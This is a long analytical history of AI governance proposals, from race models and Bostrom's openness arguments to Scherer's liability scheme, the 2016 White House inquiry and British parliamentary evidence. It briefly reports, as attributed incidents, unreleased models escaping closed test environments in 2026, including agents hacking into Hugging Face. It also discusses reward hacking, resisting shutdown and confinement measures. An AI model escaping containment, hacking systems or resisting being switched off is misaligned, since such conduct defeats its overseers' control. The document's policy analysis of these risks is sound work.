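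The paper notes that real teams, unlike those in its model, would have uncertain estimates of each other's abilities and would dislike some rivals more than others. The model also leaves out governments, customers and research that could make safety easier to achieve. Brundage, who had reviewed Bostrom's book, thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality. In comments published in the notes of an online reading group, *Superintelligence 28*, he questioned whether safety always slows a team down. Customers might prefer careful companies, and an AI system that works closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. If so, teams would have selfish reasons to invest in safety, and the table would overstate the risks. Its percentages illustrate how the incentives work and are not estimates of real danger.

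In a 2017 talk, Dafoe gave a more practical reason to worry about a race. Some people thought that value alignment might not be very hard if developers had time to test a finished system thoroughly, as drug companies test a medicine, but might be almost impossible otherwise. Dafoe found this plausible. If true, it would make time for testing as important as technical research.

### Collaboration and protective technologies

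In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed collaboration as the main answer to an AI race. He expected it to produce more investment in safety, more sharing of safety ideas, slower progress and a fairer distribution of the benefits. He saw an advantage in starting early, while nobody knew who would gain most from an agreement. But few governments yet thought the subject important enough to negotiate about.

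Bostrom suggested that people begin by spreading his "common good principle", which held that superintelligence should benefit all humanity and that its developers should serve widely shared ethical ideals. A member of the reading group objected that everyone would support this until somebody gained an advantage, and that whoever did would then be unlikely to share it. Researchers at Oxford later tried to address this problem with a "windfall clause", a company's promise to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. They wanted companies to sign before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits, when the promise would cost little.

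Bostrom also considered a joint international project, which might need to be almost completely isolated from the outside world. Brundage replied that so much secrecy makes sense only if AI can improve very quickly. If progress is long and gradual, the project would have to stay secret for decades.

The other principle, differential technological development, is about the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom assumed that people would eventually build most of the important technologies that are possible, so he thought delaying a dangerous one was useful mainly if a protective one arrived first. He wanted methods for controlling AI to come before superintelligence. But he thought it might be better for superintelligence to arrive before some other dangerous inventions, such as advanced nanotechnology, because a safe superintelligence could help people manage them. He was wary of faster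 computer hardware because it might let developers build powerful AI by brute force before they understood it.

This gives a funder some guidance, since it favours safety research over faster chips. It is less helpful within AI research, where one discovery can make systems both safer and more capable. Brundage pointed out that "AI" is too broad a category for this kind of planning, and that researchers would have to decide which kinds of AI to develop first.

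### Should AI research be open?

The race model's result on information was directly relevant to how AI laboratories worked. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their research at conferences, and OpenAI had made openness part of its name. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, circulated in 2016 and published in 2017, Bostrom asked whether more openness would be good for the world.

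Bostrom thought openness in AI development would mostly be beneficial in the short term. A company can give away software at almost no cost, and more people can then use it. Over a somewhat longer period, a company that cannot keep its ideas to itself may earn less from them and invest less in research. But Bostrom gave several reasons why companies would continue to do research anyway, including that it helps them understand other people's work. The best young researchers also prefer employers that let them publish, because publications build their reputations. He concluded that a laboratory that voluntarily became somewhat more open would probably speed up progress, and that faster progress would probably be beneficial in the near term.

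Bostrom's conclusion about the long-term effects of openness depended on what a laboratory shared. Sharing source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities could keep competitors close together when advanced AI arrived. In the race model, a close second team forces the leader to cut safety. Bostrom feared a race so close that any team would lose if it used a safety method that caused a delay or limited performance. Sharing safety techniques and goals did not have this drawback. He favoured partial openness that would let outsiders help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans.

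Secrecy is also dangerous because it could leave a small group in sole control of a very powerful system. In *Clopen AI*, an analysis published by FLI, Krakovna (2016) reported disagreement within the AI safety community and called the fear of concentrated power justified. Bostrom agreed that openness might make a monopoly less likely. The choice therefore depends partly on whether someone is more afraid of a careless race or of a successful monopolist. At the time, the argument for caution had little visible effect on the industry. Chatham House, the London policy institute, later observed that open-source approaches still seemed to be gaining influence as recently as 2017.

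### Policy goals for superintelligence

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016, revised 2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn set out what good policy should achieve if superintelligence arrives this century. To avoid defending one political philosophy, they asked how superintelligence should change people's current priorities, whatever those are.

Bostrom and colleagues looked for a simple rule that would take the weight a person gives economic equality today and return the weight that person should give it in the special circumstances of superintelligence. They compared this to a vector field, which is a map with an arrow at every point. A socialist and a libertarian start in different places on the map, but their arrows might point in a similar direction. The researchers arrived at four groups of "desiderata", or desirable properties of a policy.

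Efficiency means gaining the benefits of AI while avoiding disaster. One requirement is "conditional stabilization", the ability to stop a global catastrophe when countries fail to cooperate. Bostrom and colleagues imagined that superintelligence might lead to a doomsday weapon that is cheap to build once invented. Stopping its spread could require worldwide surveillance or strict suppression of the relevant knowledge.

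Allocation is about who receives wealth and power. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of human extinction, so some argued that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits. People also have a selfish reason to agree to sharing in advance, because nobody knows who will build superintelligence. Most would prefer guaranteed control over their own lives to a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none.

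On population, Bostrom and colleagues were concerned with new digital minds, which might suffer without anyone noticing and which their owners could copy quickly. If every digital person had a vote, a political party could win an election by creating voters. A society would then have to restrict the creation of new minds, give up equal votes or let money buy elections. They therefore wanted society to coordinate decisions about creating minds.

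Process is about how governments make decisions. One demand is that they be able to decide quickly and carry out the decision worldwide, because treaties often take years to negotiate and ratify, and major events might happen faster than that after an intelligence explosion. Another is that they be willing to rethink basic ideas such as consent. If an AI system can persuade anyone of anything, a person's agreement may mean little unless they have their own AI adviser.

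An obvious criticism is that these goals are not policies. *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, concedes in its abstract that concrete options "will require additional work". The goals can also conflict. For example, an organisation that could impose surveillance on the whole world at short notice would itself be a dangerous concentration of power.

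The method is also less neutral than it appears. Bostrom and colleagues wanted to limit sudden changes in who holds wealth, but they acknowledged in a footnote that a random reshuffling would benefit the poor on average. They answered that people who favour redistribution usually want less inequality, not for a few poor people to change places with the rich. That is true, but it gives a poor person little reason to prefer continuity. The paper is most useful as a checklist for evaluating other people's plans.

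### Altman's proposals of 2015

In two posts on his personal blog in early 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and said that governments should regulate its development. He was then running the start-up investor Y Combinator and had not yet co-founded OpenAI.

First, he wanted governments to monitor progress. They would look for groups that seemed to be training such a system or receiving help from one. Companies would regularly show regulators what their systems could do, but would not have to reveal their methods. If regulators kept the results confidential, this would avoid the problem in the race model, where teams become more reckless as they learn about each other.

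Altman also proposed safeguards for any project that passed a certain level of capability. Developers would work only on computers with no outside connection, a person would approve each round of the software's self-improvement, and outsiders would review parts of the code. He was not optimistic that these measures would prevent anything except accidental errors.

Altman's third proposal was much harder to carry out because nobody knew how to build a system that would reliably obey it. It would have legally required the first superhuman system to do no harm to humanity and to have no effect on the world except to detect other such systems. His request for generous public funding of safety research was more practical, since the research might eventually make compliance possible.

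### Scherer's agency and the liability rule

In March 2016, Gates said he had seen no concrete proposal for regulating AI. Soon afterward, a Harvard law journal published a detailed one, Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). Scherer first explained why ordinary regulation would be difficult to apply to AI. Developers can work with little visible equipment, and people in different places can write parts of a system without coordinating. Outsiders may also be unable to find a dangerous feature in the finished product.

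Waiting until after an accident has a different problem, because AI systems can produce solutions their designers did not foresee. Scherer's example was C-Path, a program that analysed breast cancer samples and found that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's outcome better than the cancer cells did, contrary to what most doctors believed. People want AI partly because it can make such discoveries. But if a court considers a harmful action equally unforeseeable, it may decide that holding the designer liable would be unfair, and the victim may receive no compensation.

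Scherer, an American lawyer, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act that would work as follows:

1. The legislature creates an agency and sets its purpose, which is to keep AI safe, secure, under human control and aligned with human interests.
2. The agency's board writes a definition of AI, which the legislature must ratify, and publishes safety standards.
3. A developer tests its system in a closed environment. The agency might forbid tests on networked computers, on robots or on systems above a certain amount of computing power.
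4. The developer applies for certification and hands over its complete source code and test results. The agency then runs its own tests.
5. If the system passes, the agency certifies it, perhaps only for particular uses or with particular safety procedures.
6. If the system later causes harm, a court decides whether it still matches the certified version and applies the appropriate liability rule.

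The agency could not ban uncertified AI, but companies would want certification because it would reduce their liability. The makers and sellers of a certified system would be liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Anyone who made or sold an uncertified system would face strict liability, which applies even if they were careful. Their liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them.

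An AI system that controls the cooling at a chemical plant could make an error that causes $10 million of damage to nearby homes. Three different companies might have designed, sold and operated the system.

If the system is uncertified, the homeowners need to prove only that it caused their losses. They can choose to collect all $10 million from the operator, perhaps because it has the most money. The operator can then sue the other two companies for their shares. If the designer is bankrupt, the operator may never recover the designer's share.

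If the system is certified, the homeowners must show that somebody was negligent. If they prove that the designer ignored a known fault, but all three companies are insolvent and can pay only $4 million, a fund run by the agency would cover the remaining $6 million. The homeowners would receive nothing if every company took reasonable care.

The last outcome is a weakness in the design. Scherer worried that unforeseeable behaviour would leave victims without compensation, yet certification could do the same. He was relying on the agency's tests to make such accidents rare. If the operator had altered the software after certification and before the accident, the operator would face strict liability and the designer would still be liable only for negligence.

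Neither liability rule works well for the largest risks. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and nobody can collect damages after human extinction. Scherer accepted that a catastrophic risk might justify something closer to American drug regulation, under which a company cannot sell a drug without approval. He also mentioned milder alternatives, including compulsory insurance, public funding of safety research, and a requirement that companies publish their code.

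Lawyers and policy researchers were still developing these ideas a decade later. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* described American regulation before release as "anemic", which leaves much of the regulation of AI to the general law on injuries. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed a voluntary system close to Scherer's, in which private bodies under government supervision would certify developers and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a draft bill for state legislatures, would treat the most advanced AI development as an ultra-hazardous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. This is much narrower than strict liability for all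 uncertified AI.

### Musk's call for a regulator, and the objections

On 15 July 2017, Musk told a meeting of American state governors in Rhode Island that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilisation and that governments should regulate it before a disaster. He said that governments usually create a regulator only after many people have been hurt and the public has complained for years, and that this would be too late with AI. His remarks at MIT in 2014 had been more tentative. By July 2017, British parliamentarians had also suggested a standing commission, and members of the European Parliament had suggested a European agency.

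Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew exactly what they would govern. Musk answered that a new agency should first learn about the technology and write rules only once it understood the problem. This is reasonable, because inspectors can gather information without telling companies how to build anything. Altman's plan for companies to demonstrate their systems to regulators would have served the same purpose. But an agency that only observes would share the main weakness of the White House's monitoring plan.

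Others objected that a law cannot regulate something nobody can define, and Scherer took the objection seriously. The leading AI textbook offered eight definitions, and people tended to stop calling a task "intelligent" once computers could do it. He defined AI as machines that perform tasks which would require intelligence if a person did them, but admitted that this was circular. A definition that included every program pursuing a goal would cover harmless chess software. He therefore proposed that the agency's specialists write the definition and review it regularly.

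A regulator can avoid having to define intelligence by using a measurable property that often accompanies danger, such as the amount of computing power a system uses. Scherer suggested a computing-power threshold for his testing rules, and some later laws adopted one. But a developer may find a way to build an equally dangerous system with less computing power.

The third objection was that strict rules would drive AI companies abroad. Musk told the governors that aviation regulation had not driven Boeing out of the United States. The comparison partly holds, because AI companies also need skilled employees, investors and customers in rich countries. But an aircraft maker must satisfy American regulators to sell planes in the United States, wherever it builds them. A superintelligence could affect Americans even if its developer never sold anything in the country. Bostrom and colleagues described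 the wider problem as a race to the bottom, in which countries with strict rules lose business to those without them.

Events in 2026 also showed that harm can occur before a product goes on sale. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* recounts how unreleased models broke out of closed environments inside AI companies and reached the internet. In one case, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company. Altman and Scherer had both wanted isolated testing. These incidents support their concern and suggest that a regulator would have to check whether the isolation works.

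### The race between countries

An effective response to companies moving abroad would require several governments to cooperate, but by 2026 many American politicians spoke of AI as a race with China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argued that such a race has three dangers: a country might lose the race, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of AI altogether. The 2013 model includes the first and third dangers but not war, because its teams can compete only by building AI.

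The 2013 model's most surprising conclusion was that teams were more careful when they did not know one another's capabilities. Once war is possible, however, the same secrecy could make governments more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues pointed out that governments cannot count AI systems as easily as planes or missiles, and that tests of their abilities are often imprecise. Two countries might therefore both believe that they could win a war, and both might be willing to fight. A government may also be tempted to attack first if it believes that a rival's superintelligence could soon destroy its nuclear weapons.

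Some people doubt that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could still protect nuclear forces. Others think spies would soon steal any breakthrough. Rendall and colleagues answer that a mistaken fear of attack can still start a war during a crisis.

They also treated enmity as something that governments can change. The 2013 model holds enmity fixed, but a country that announces a race may persuade its rival to join. They judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they were right, the United States could create the competition it said it must win. They recommended that the United States improve AI safety at home, seek cooperation abroad and avoid provoking China.

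In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI responded by proposing an agreement between the United States and China on the pace of progress, with limits on trade as leverage. Armstrong and colleagues had suggested in 2013 that rivals could agree to take more care than competition would otherwise allow. Each country would need a way to check the other's progress before it could rely on such an agreement, and AI is much harder to inspect than missiles are.

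## The White House inquiry of 2016

Most of these proposals needed a government to carry them out. In 2016 the White House spent five months asking scientists, companies and the public what the United States should do about AI, and published its conclusions on 12 October. The inquiry was mostly about jobs, self-driving cars and unfair decisions by software, but it also reached an official judgement on superintelligence. That judgement depended on an argument about which policies would be sensible in any case.

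### The subcommittee and the workshops

On 3 May 2016, Ed Felten, the deputy chief technology officer, announced a series of public workshops. Fortune (2016) gave lost jobs and autonomous weapons as examples of the risks the workshops might cover. That month the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI. Felten led it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Twenty departments and agencies joined, from the Social Security Administration to the CIA, along with seven White House offices. The subcommittee had no regulatory power and was set up to follow the technology, share good practice and advise on research.

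OSTP (2016) planned four workshops and later added a fifth, in Palo Alto:

| Date | City | Subject | Hosts alongside OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | AAAI, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
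| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic effects | National Economic Council, New York University |

More than 2,000 people attended in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online.

The Pittsburgh workshop came closest to the subject of long-term risk, but its organisers held it for a more practical reason. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) said that many technical leaders saw a lack of confidence in AI's safety as the main limit on its use. Its example was a self-driving car passing through roadworks on a rainy night. The car's safety is harder to guarantee if its software keeps learning, and harder still if it must deal with other systems that are also learning.

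*Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016) announced 17 technical experts for the public event, including researchers from Uber, the car-parts maker ZF and the military research agency DARPA. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016), none of them represented FHI, CSER, FLI or MIRI. Richard Mallah of FLI spoke a day earlier at the university's preparatory technical workshop.

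Mallah argued there that even a slight mismatch between an AI system's goals and human values could have very bad results. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said that scientists should respond to public concern about superintelligence, and noted that some experts shared it. Dario Amodei, then at Google, described the long-term dangers as extreme versions of ordinary accidents. He thought it was too early to work on them directly and recommended starting with the safety of current systems. The White House later took a similar position.

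Several speakers were more worried about the public's reaction to an accident. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, feared that an accident could halt AI research. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI to genetically modified crops, which Europeans had largely rejected. Someone asked John Launchbury of DARPA whether a country in an AI arms race should be slow and secure or fast and risky. He answered that it should be fast and secure. That would be best if possible, but in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team often has to give up some safety to stay ahead.

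### What the public told the White House

OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), or RFI, came out the day before the Pittsburgh event. It invited comments on subjects including law, the economy, gaps in research and "the safety and control issues for AI". People had until 22 July to reply. The White House (2016) announced in September that it had received 161 responses.

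Anyone could respond, and the quality varied widely. The published collection, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), opens with a start-up's detailed submission on hospitals and city services. A few pages later, someone signing as a concerned truck driver warns that AI will take away one of the most common jobs in the country. Two of the first ten responses mention the film *The Terminator*. Another respondent wanted AI technology in the public domain, arguing that a few owners of a superintelligence could threaten democracy. There were slightly fewer than 161 respondents, because one person sent three comments and a student's comment appears twice.

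MIRI later republished extracts from 14 responses that dealt with AI safety or the long-term future of AI. The extracts show what people disagreed about, but not how many held each view.

Nick Bostrom, writing for FHI, named four research topics he considered ready for funding. "Scalable oversight" means keeping a learning system behaving as intended when people can check its work only occasionally. "Interruptibility" means removing any incentive for a system to resist being switched off. Research on "reward hacking" would stop systems from earning their rewards in unintended ways, such as by causing problems in order to solve them. "Value learning" would let a system work out what people want from their behaviour, even when that behaviour is irrational.

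Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI also wanted public money for value alignment, so that researchers could start early instead of reacting to serious problems later. Andrew Critch of MIRI thought machine-learning researchers lacked a "security mindset". Computer security teams spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems, whereas machine-learning researchers often build something and see what happens. He thought this trial and error was useful in 2016 but would be a reckless way to finish building a superintelligence.

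These organisations had an interest in the outcome, since they did the kind of research they wanted the government to fund. Bostrom's letter cited work by his own institute. But others shared the concern. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Huw Price of Cambridge recalled that I. J. Good, the statistician who first described an intelligence explosion, had tried to estimate the value of a machine that could cause one. Good started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the British economy, and guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much, though he did not know whether the figure would be positive or negative.

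Other respondents thought such talk was itself harmful. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, said that most researchers were sceptical about the prospects of superintelligence and that false fears should not hold back their work. However, most of the AAAI fellows who answered Etzioni's survey did expect superintelligence eventually. Sven Koenig, writing for another society of AI researchers, warned that exaggerated hopes were as harmful as exaggerated fears. Such hopes could lead people to use AI where it does not work, and researchers could then lose funding because of the disappointment.

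Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, wrote that fears of "rogue AI" assume that machines can become conscious and develop a will of their own. This misses the argument, which does not depend on machines being conscious. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, explained in his own response that the danger was a system that pursues its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals are not quite what people intended.

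Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, had a better objection: he thought officials should not speak as if the risk of a runaway AI were known to exist, because nobody could quantify it. This is a good reason for careful language, but it does not show that the risk is small. Hagemann also argued that private organisations such as OpenAI were already ahead of the government on these questions, but OpenAI's own letter asked the government for help.

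The two sides were much closer on what the government should do. AAAI wanted it to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. Google and X, its sister company for experimental projects, endorsed the research programme in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and five colleagues. AAAI also asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some fields so that people could supervise them. It gave the example of financial trading, where firms were already competing to make decisions as fast as possible. This proposal was more intrusive than anything in MIRI's extracts from FHI or OpenAI.

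### Adapting the rules that already existed

The National Science and Technology Council reported a general consensus among respondents that "broad regulation" of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at the time. It did not say how many had addressed the question. Some people who feared superintelligence shared this view. Soares advised against broad regulation because experts disagreed so much about the future and AI could do a great deal of good in the meantime. A panel in Pittsburgh had discussed how the government might make AI safer, and nobody on it was willing to say that the government should regulate the design of AI systems. The panelists preferred guidance and standards for certification.

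The Council therefore recommended starting from existing law. It said regulators should first ask which risks AI adds to a product and which it removes. They should then check whether current rules already cover those risks, and adapt the rules if necessary. If a new rule would be expensive or slow down useful inventions, they should look for a cheaper way to achieve the same level of safety.

Drones were one of its examples. In August 2016 a new federal rule allowed people to fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds for work. The drones had to fly by day, no higher than 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and away from people. Officials planned to relax these limits as they gathered evidence about what was safe.

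This method works well for drones because a crash in an empty field does little harm and regulators can learn from it. It would not work for a system whose first serious failure is irreversible, the case that worried Bostrom. There was also very little existing regulation to adapt, because no agency supervised the training of AI systems in general.

The main exception was in the military. Since 2012, the Defense Department had required senior officials to approve any weapon that could select and attack targets by itself, first before formal development began and again before anyone used it. The government had therefore already accepted, for one kind of AI, that it might need to stop a project before it was finished.

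### The argument for leaving policy alone

The National Science and Technology Council devoted four paragraphs to superintelligence. It described how an intelligence explosion might happen and acknowledged that the worst outcome would be human extinction. In a footnote, it added that such an explosion was far from certain and might not be possible. Machine intelligence might instead keep improving gradually after it had overtaken people. The Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

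The long timeline was part of the reason, but the Council also had an argument that did not require settling the dispute between Bostrom and his critics. It wrote that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The best way to prepare for speculative risks, it argued, was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI was already causing, and to invest in research on more advanced systems and how to manage them.

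The argument is easier to test as a calculation. Suppose that a policy costs c and brings a benefit a, whether or not the fears are justified. If they are justified, it brings an additional benefit b. The probability that they are justified is p. The policy is worth adopting if

a + p × b > c

If a policy's near-term benefits exceed its cost, it is worthwhile even if the long-term risk is zero, so people can support it without agreeing about superintelligence. For example, a $10 million programme to protect AI systems from hackers might prevent $15 million of ordinary theft. The Council was in effect claiming that nearly all sensible near-term policies met this condition.

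### Where the argument holds

Computer security is the clearest case. A laboratory needs to keep thieves out and its software contained, however capable that software is. The unreleased models that broke out of closed test environments in 2026 were not superintelligent, but better isolation would have helped contain them.

Much of the technical research also serves both purposes. To explain it, the Council borrowed the example of a cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which divides the ways such a robot could go wrong into five problems:

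- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it when it sees no mess, so it covers the mess or switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a lost phone, without asking the owner about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It can experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
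- **Changed surroundings.** Habits that it learned in a factory may be dangerous in an office.

A company that sells cleaning robots has to solve these problems whether or not it knows Bostrom's work. Two of them, reward hacking and scalable oversight, were also on his list for FHI. This overlap is good evidence for the Council's claim, because people who disagreed about superintelligence had independently asked for some of the same work.

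However, the overlap is incomplete. Bostrom's other two topics were interruptibility and value learning. A household robot needs a reliable off switch, but its owner can usually unplug it or carry it out of the room. Research into why a very capable system might resist being switched off is much more valuable if such systems will be built.

The two problems also begin to differ when it comes to testing. At Pittsburgh, Moore said that the best available protection against unintended results was to make a long list of bad outcomes and write a test for each. The Council illustrated the need for this with photo-captioning software that had labelled some close-up pictures of dark-skinned people as gorillas. The software had been accurate on most photographs, and its developers had not thought to check this case, though they could look for the fault once they knew about it.

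In his response to the RFI, Anthony Aguirre of FLI explained that a list might not be enough for more advanced systems, because people take so much for granted when they describe what they want that they cannot reliably think of what they have left out. Moore's method is still useful, but it depends on surviving the mistakes that nobody listed.

### Where the argument fails

Some policies are worth their cost only if the fears are justified. Suppose that inspecting general AI projects would cost $10 million and bring $2 million of benefits in any case, plus $1 billion if superintelligence turned out to be dangerous. The inspections would be worthwhile if the probability of danger were greater than 0.8 percent. An official who puts it at 0.1 percent should reject them, and one who puts it at 5 percent should adopt them. To agree on a policy, the two would have to discuss how likely the danger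 is.

An agreement between rival developers to slow down and a legal power to halt a project are both policies of this kind, because they delay useful products. Soares had recommended a similar but milder measure, which was to give companies and countries incentives to develop AI together in the long term, to prevent a race. The Council recommended more contact with other governments to exchange information and cooperate on research, but none of its 23 recommendations was about preventing a race.

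The Council could reply that it was writing only about the near to medium term, when there would be no superintelligence project to halt. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on the forecast after all. It also assumes that governments can wait to prepare until the danger is close. Treaties and new agencies take years to establish, and Bostrom had seen an advantage in starting early.

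Even where both officials would choose the same policy, they might disagree about its scale. Someone who thinks the research might prevent human extinction would want a much larger programme than someone who is worried only about cleaning robots. The Council favoured investment in managing the challenges of more advanced AI, but its recommendation on long-term research did not mention safety or set aside any money for it.

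Other policies look good if the fears are wrong and bad if they are right. The Council wanted a steady increase in AI research. Jason Furman, the president's chief economic adviser, had said at the New York workshop that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Faster progress is plainly desirable if its main effect is economic growth, but if general AI is dangerous, faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control it. The Council allowed for exceptions by writing "almost exactly the same", but it did not identify any, and decisions about such policies are among the most important a government would have to make.

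### How MIRI and Bill Hibbard responded

MIRI nevertheless called the result "very promising" and described the policy recommendations on general AI as reasonable. It was pleased that the White House had discussed the subject seriously and supported research on long-term challenges. MIRI expected this to start a deeper conversation among researchers. Its reaction is less surprising given that it had asked for technical research and no broad regulation, and the Council had broadly agreed with both.

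Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin computer scientist who had published the book *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002, was much more critical. *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) began with a quiz about what AI's promise resembled. The choices were the hookah, mobile computing, and the first appearance of life on Earth together with the evolution of the human brain. The White House had chosen mobile computing, but Hibbard thought the last answer was correct. He suspected its officials knew better but did not want to alarm the public.

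Hibbard offered no evidence for that suspicion. He also somewhat overstated the comparison's official standing. The Council had written that many people compared AI's promise to mobile computing, in a passage about uses such as health care and transport. But he was right that the choice of comparison affects policy, since a government would not normally be reorganised because of a technology like mobile computing.

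Hibbard was particularly concerned about inequality. He argued that human brains are all roughly equal in ability, but artificial ones could differ as much as buildings or ships do. Rich people could buy more intelligence and use it to become richer. Eventually, ordinary people might not understand the language the most intelligent minds used to discuss policy.

Hibbard therefore wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He accepted that this might help criminals build dangerous ones, so he proposed that governments search for powerful AI systems as they already do for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He also pointed to Volkswagen, which had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software, as proof that respectable companies need watching too.

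Such a search would be very expensive, and few people would support it merely to prevent faulty products, so it is a good example of a policy that the Council's argument does not cover. Full public disclosure has a different problem, since the race model suggests it would be safer for developers to give the information only to a regulator.

### The research plan and the Senate hearing

The White House published a second document on 12 October, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. It set out seven strategies for federally funded research, one of which was to make AI systems safe and secure. Under that heading, officials discussed long-term risk in more technical detail than the Council had in its main report. They considered systems that might eventually rewrite their own software, and called for research in four areas:

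- ways for a system to monitor whether its behaviour still matches its designers' original goals
- methods of confining a system while people evaluate it
- value learning
- sets of values that a system would keep even as it modified itself

This was close to what FHI and MIRI had been asking for. Altman and Scherer had also included confinement in their proposals for testing. But the plan set priorities without giving any agency a budget or a specific research programme, so its effect depended on whether agencies chose to fund the work.

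The White House published a third report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, in December. It warned that drivers, cashiers and some other workers were likely to lose their jobs or see them change, and recommended education, retraining and help for people between jobs. Its release met one of the Council's recommendations, which was to produce this report by the end of the year.

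On 30 November 2016 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". The witnesses were Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Horvitz and Moore, who had both spoken at Pittsburgh. None of the four came from the main long-term risk groups. Cruz was concerned that the United States would develop AI too slowly and might lose its lead to countries such as China and Russia.

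### After January 2017

Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2017, exactly 100 days after the Council published its report. The recommendations did not bind him. OSTP also had no permanent director for almost two years, until the Senate confirmed one in January 2019.

In 2018 the new administration created a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to coordinate work across federal agencies. The *OSTP AI Petition*, a complaint from EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, objected to how the committee operated. The committee's charter named only the private sector as a source of outside advice, and its first meeting, on 27 June 2018, was closed to the public. EPIC found no sign that the members had discussed accountability, transparency, ethics or fairness. They may have done so without publishing it, but in 2016 officials had discussed such questions at a workshop that anyone could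 watch.

The research plan lasted longer. Later in 2018, the government, on behalf of the same Select Committee, asked for public comments on how to update the plan, as AAAI (2018) noted in its reply. The updated plan, released in 2019, kept all seven original strategies, including the one on safety and security, and added an eighth on partnerships between the government and industry.

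## Parliaments in Britain and Europe, and international bodies

On 12 October 2016, the day the White House published its report on AI, a committee of British MPs published its own. Both advised against broad regulation for the time being. But the MPs also wanted a permanent commission on AI to tell ministers if the technology's progress needed legal limits, which ministers never created. The European Parliament, the United Nations and the governments of Japan and China discussed AI's dangers in the same period, but they seldom wrote more than a sentence or two about long-term risk.

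### Why the Commons opened an inquiry

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee is a group of MPs from several parties who scrutinise the Government's use of science. As part of their "evidence check" work, they asked the Government for a short statement of the evidence behind its policy on AI. According to their report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the Government could not produce one, so the MPs launched their own inquiry in March 2016. They thought policymakers usually examine a new technology too late to influence it, and hoped this inquiry would be "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant".

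The MPs asked for evidence on four subjects: jobs and skills, the economic and social benefits of AI, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. Only the last of these could cover long-term risk. They received 67 written submissions, including ones from DeepMind, BAE Systems, the Law Society and a group of 61 primary school children. FHI, CSER and FLI sent a joint submission with the Global Priorities Project, another group concerned with long-term risk.

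Twelve witnesses spoke to the committee on 24 May and 28 June 2016. They included engineers, research funders, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, and managers from Microsoft, Deloitte and the robot maker ABB. Only one, Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI, worked on long-term risk.

The Government's evidence was thin. It wrote that lawyers, computer scientists and the national academies were discussing AI's wider effects, but did not list itself among the participants. When the MPs asked about its role, it said it had "a role to play in managing and mitigating any risks that might arise" and would keep working with the academies and others.

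### What Owen Cotton-Barratt told the MPs

At the start of the first session (*Oral evidence*, 2016), Nicola Blackwood, chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, quoted Musk's phrase about summoning the demon and asked how close general AI was. Nick Jennings, who represented a Royal Society working group on machine learning, called it "an extremely long way away". He still wanted public discussion to start at once, so that people would know the facts before they formed opinions.

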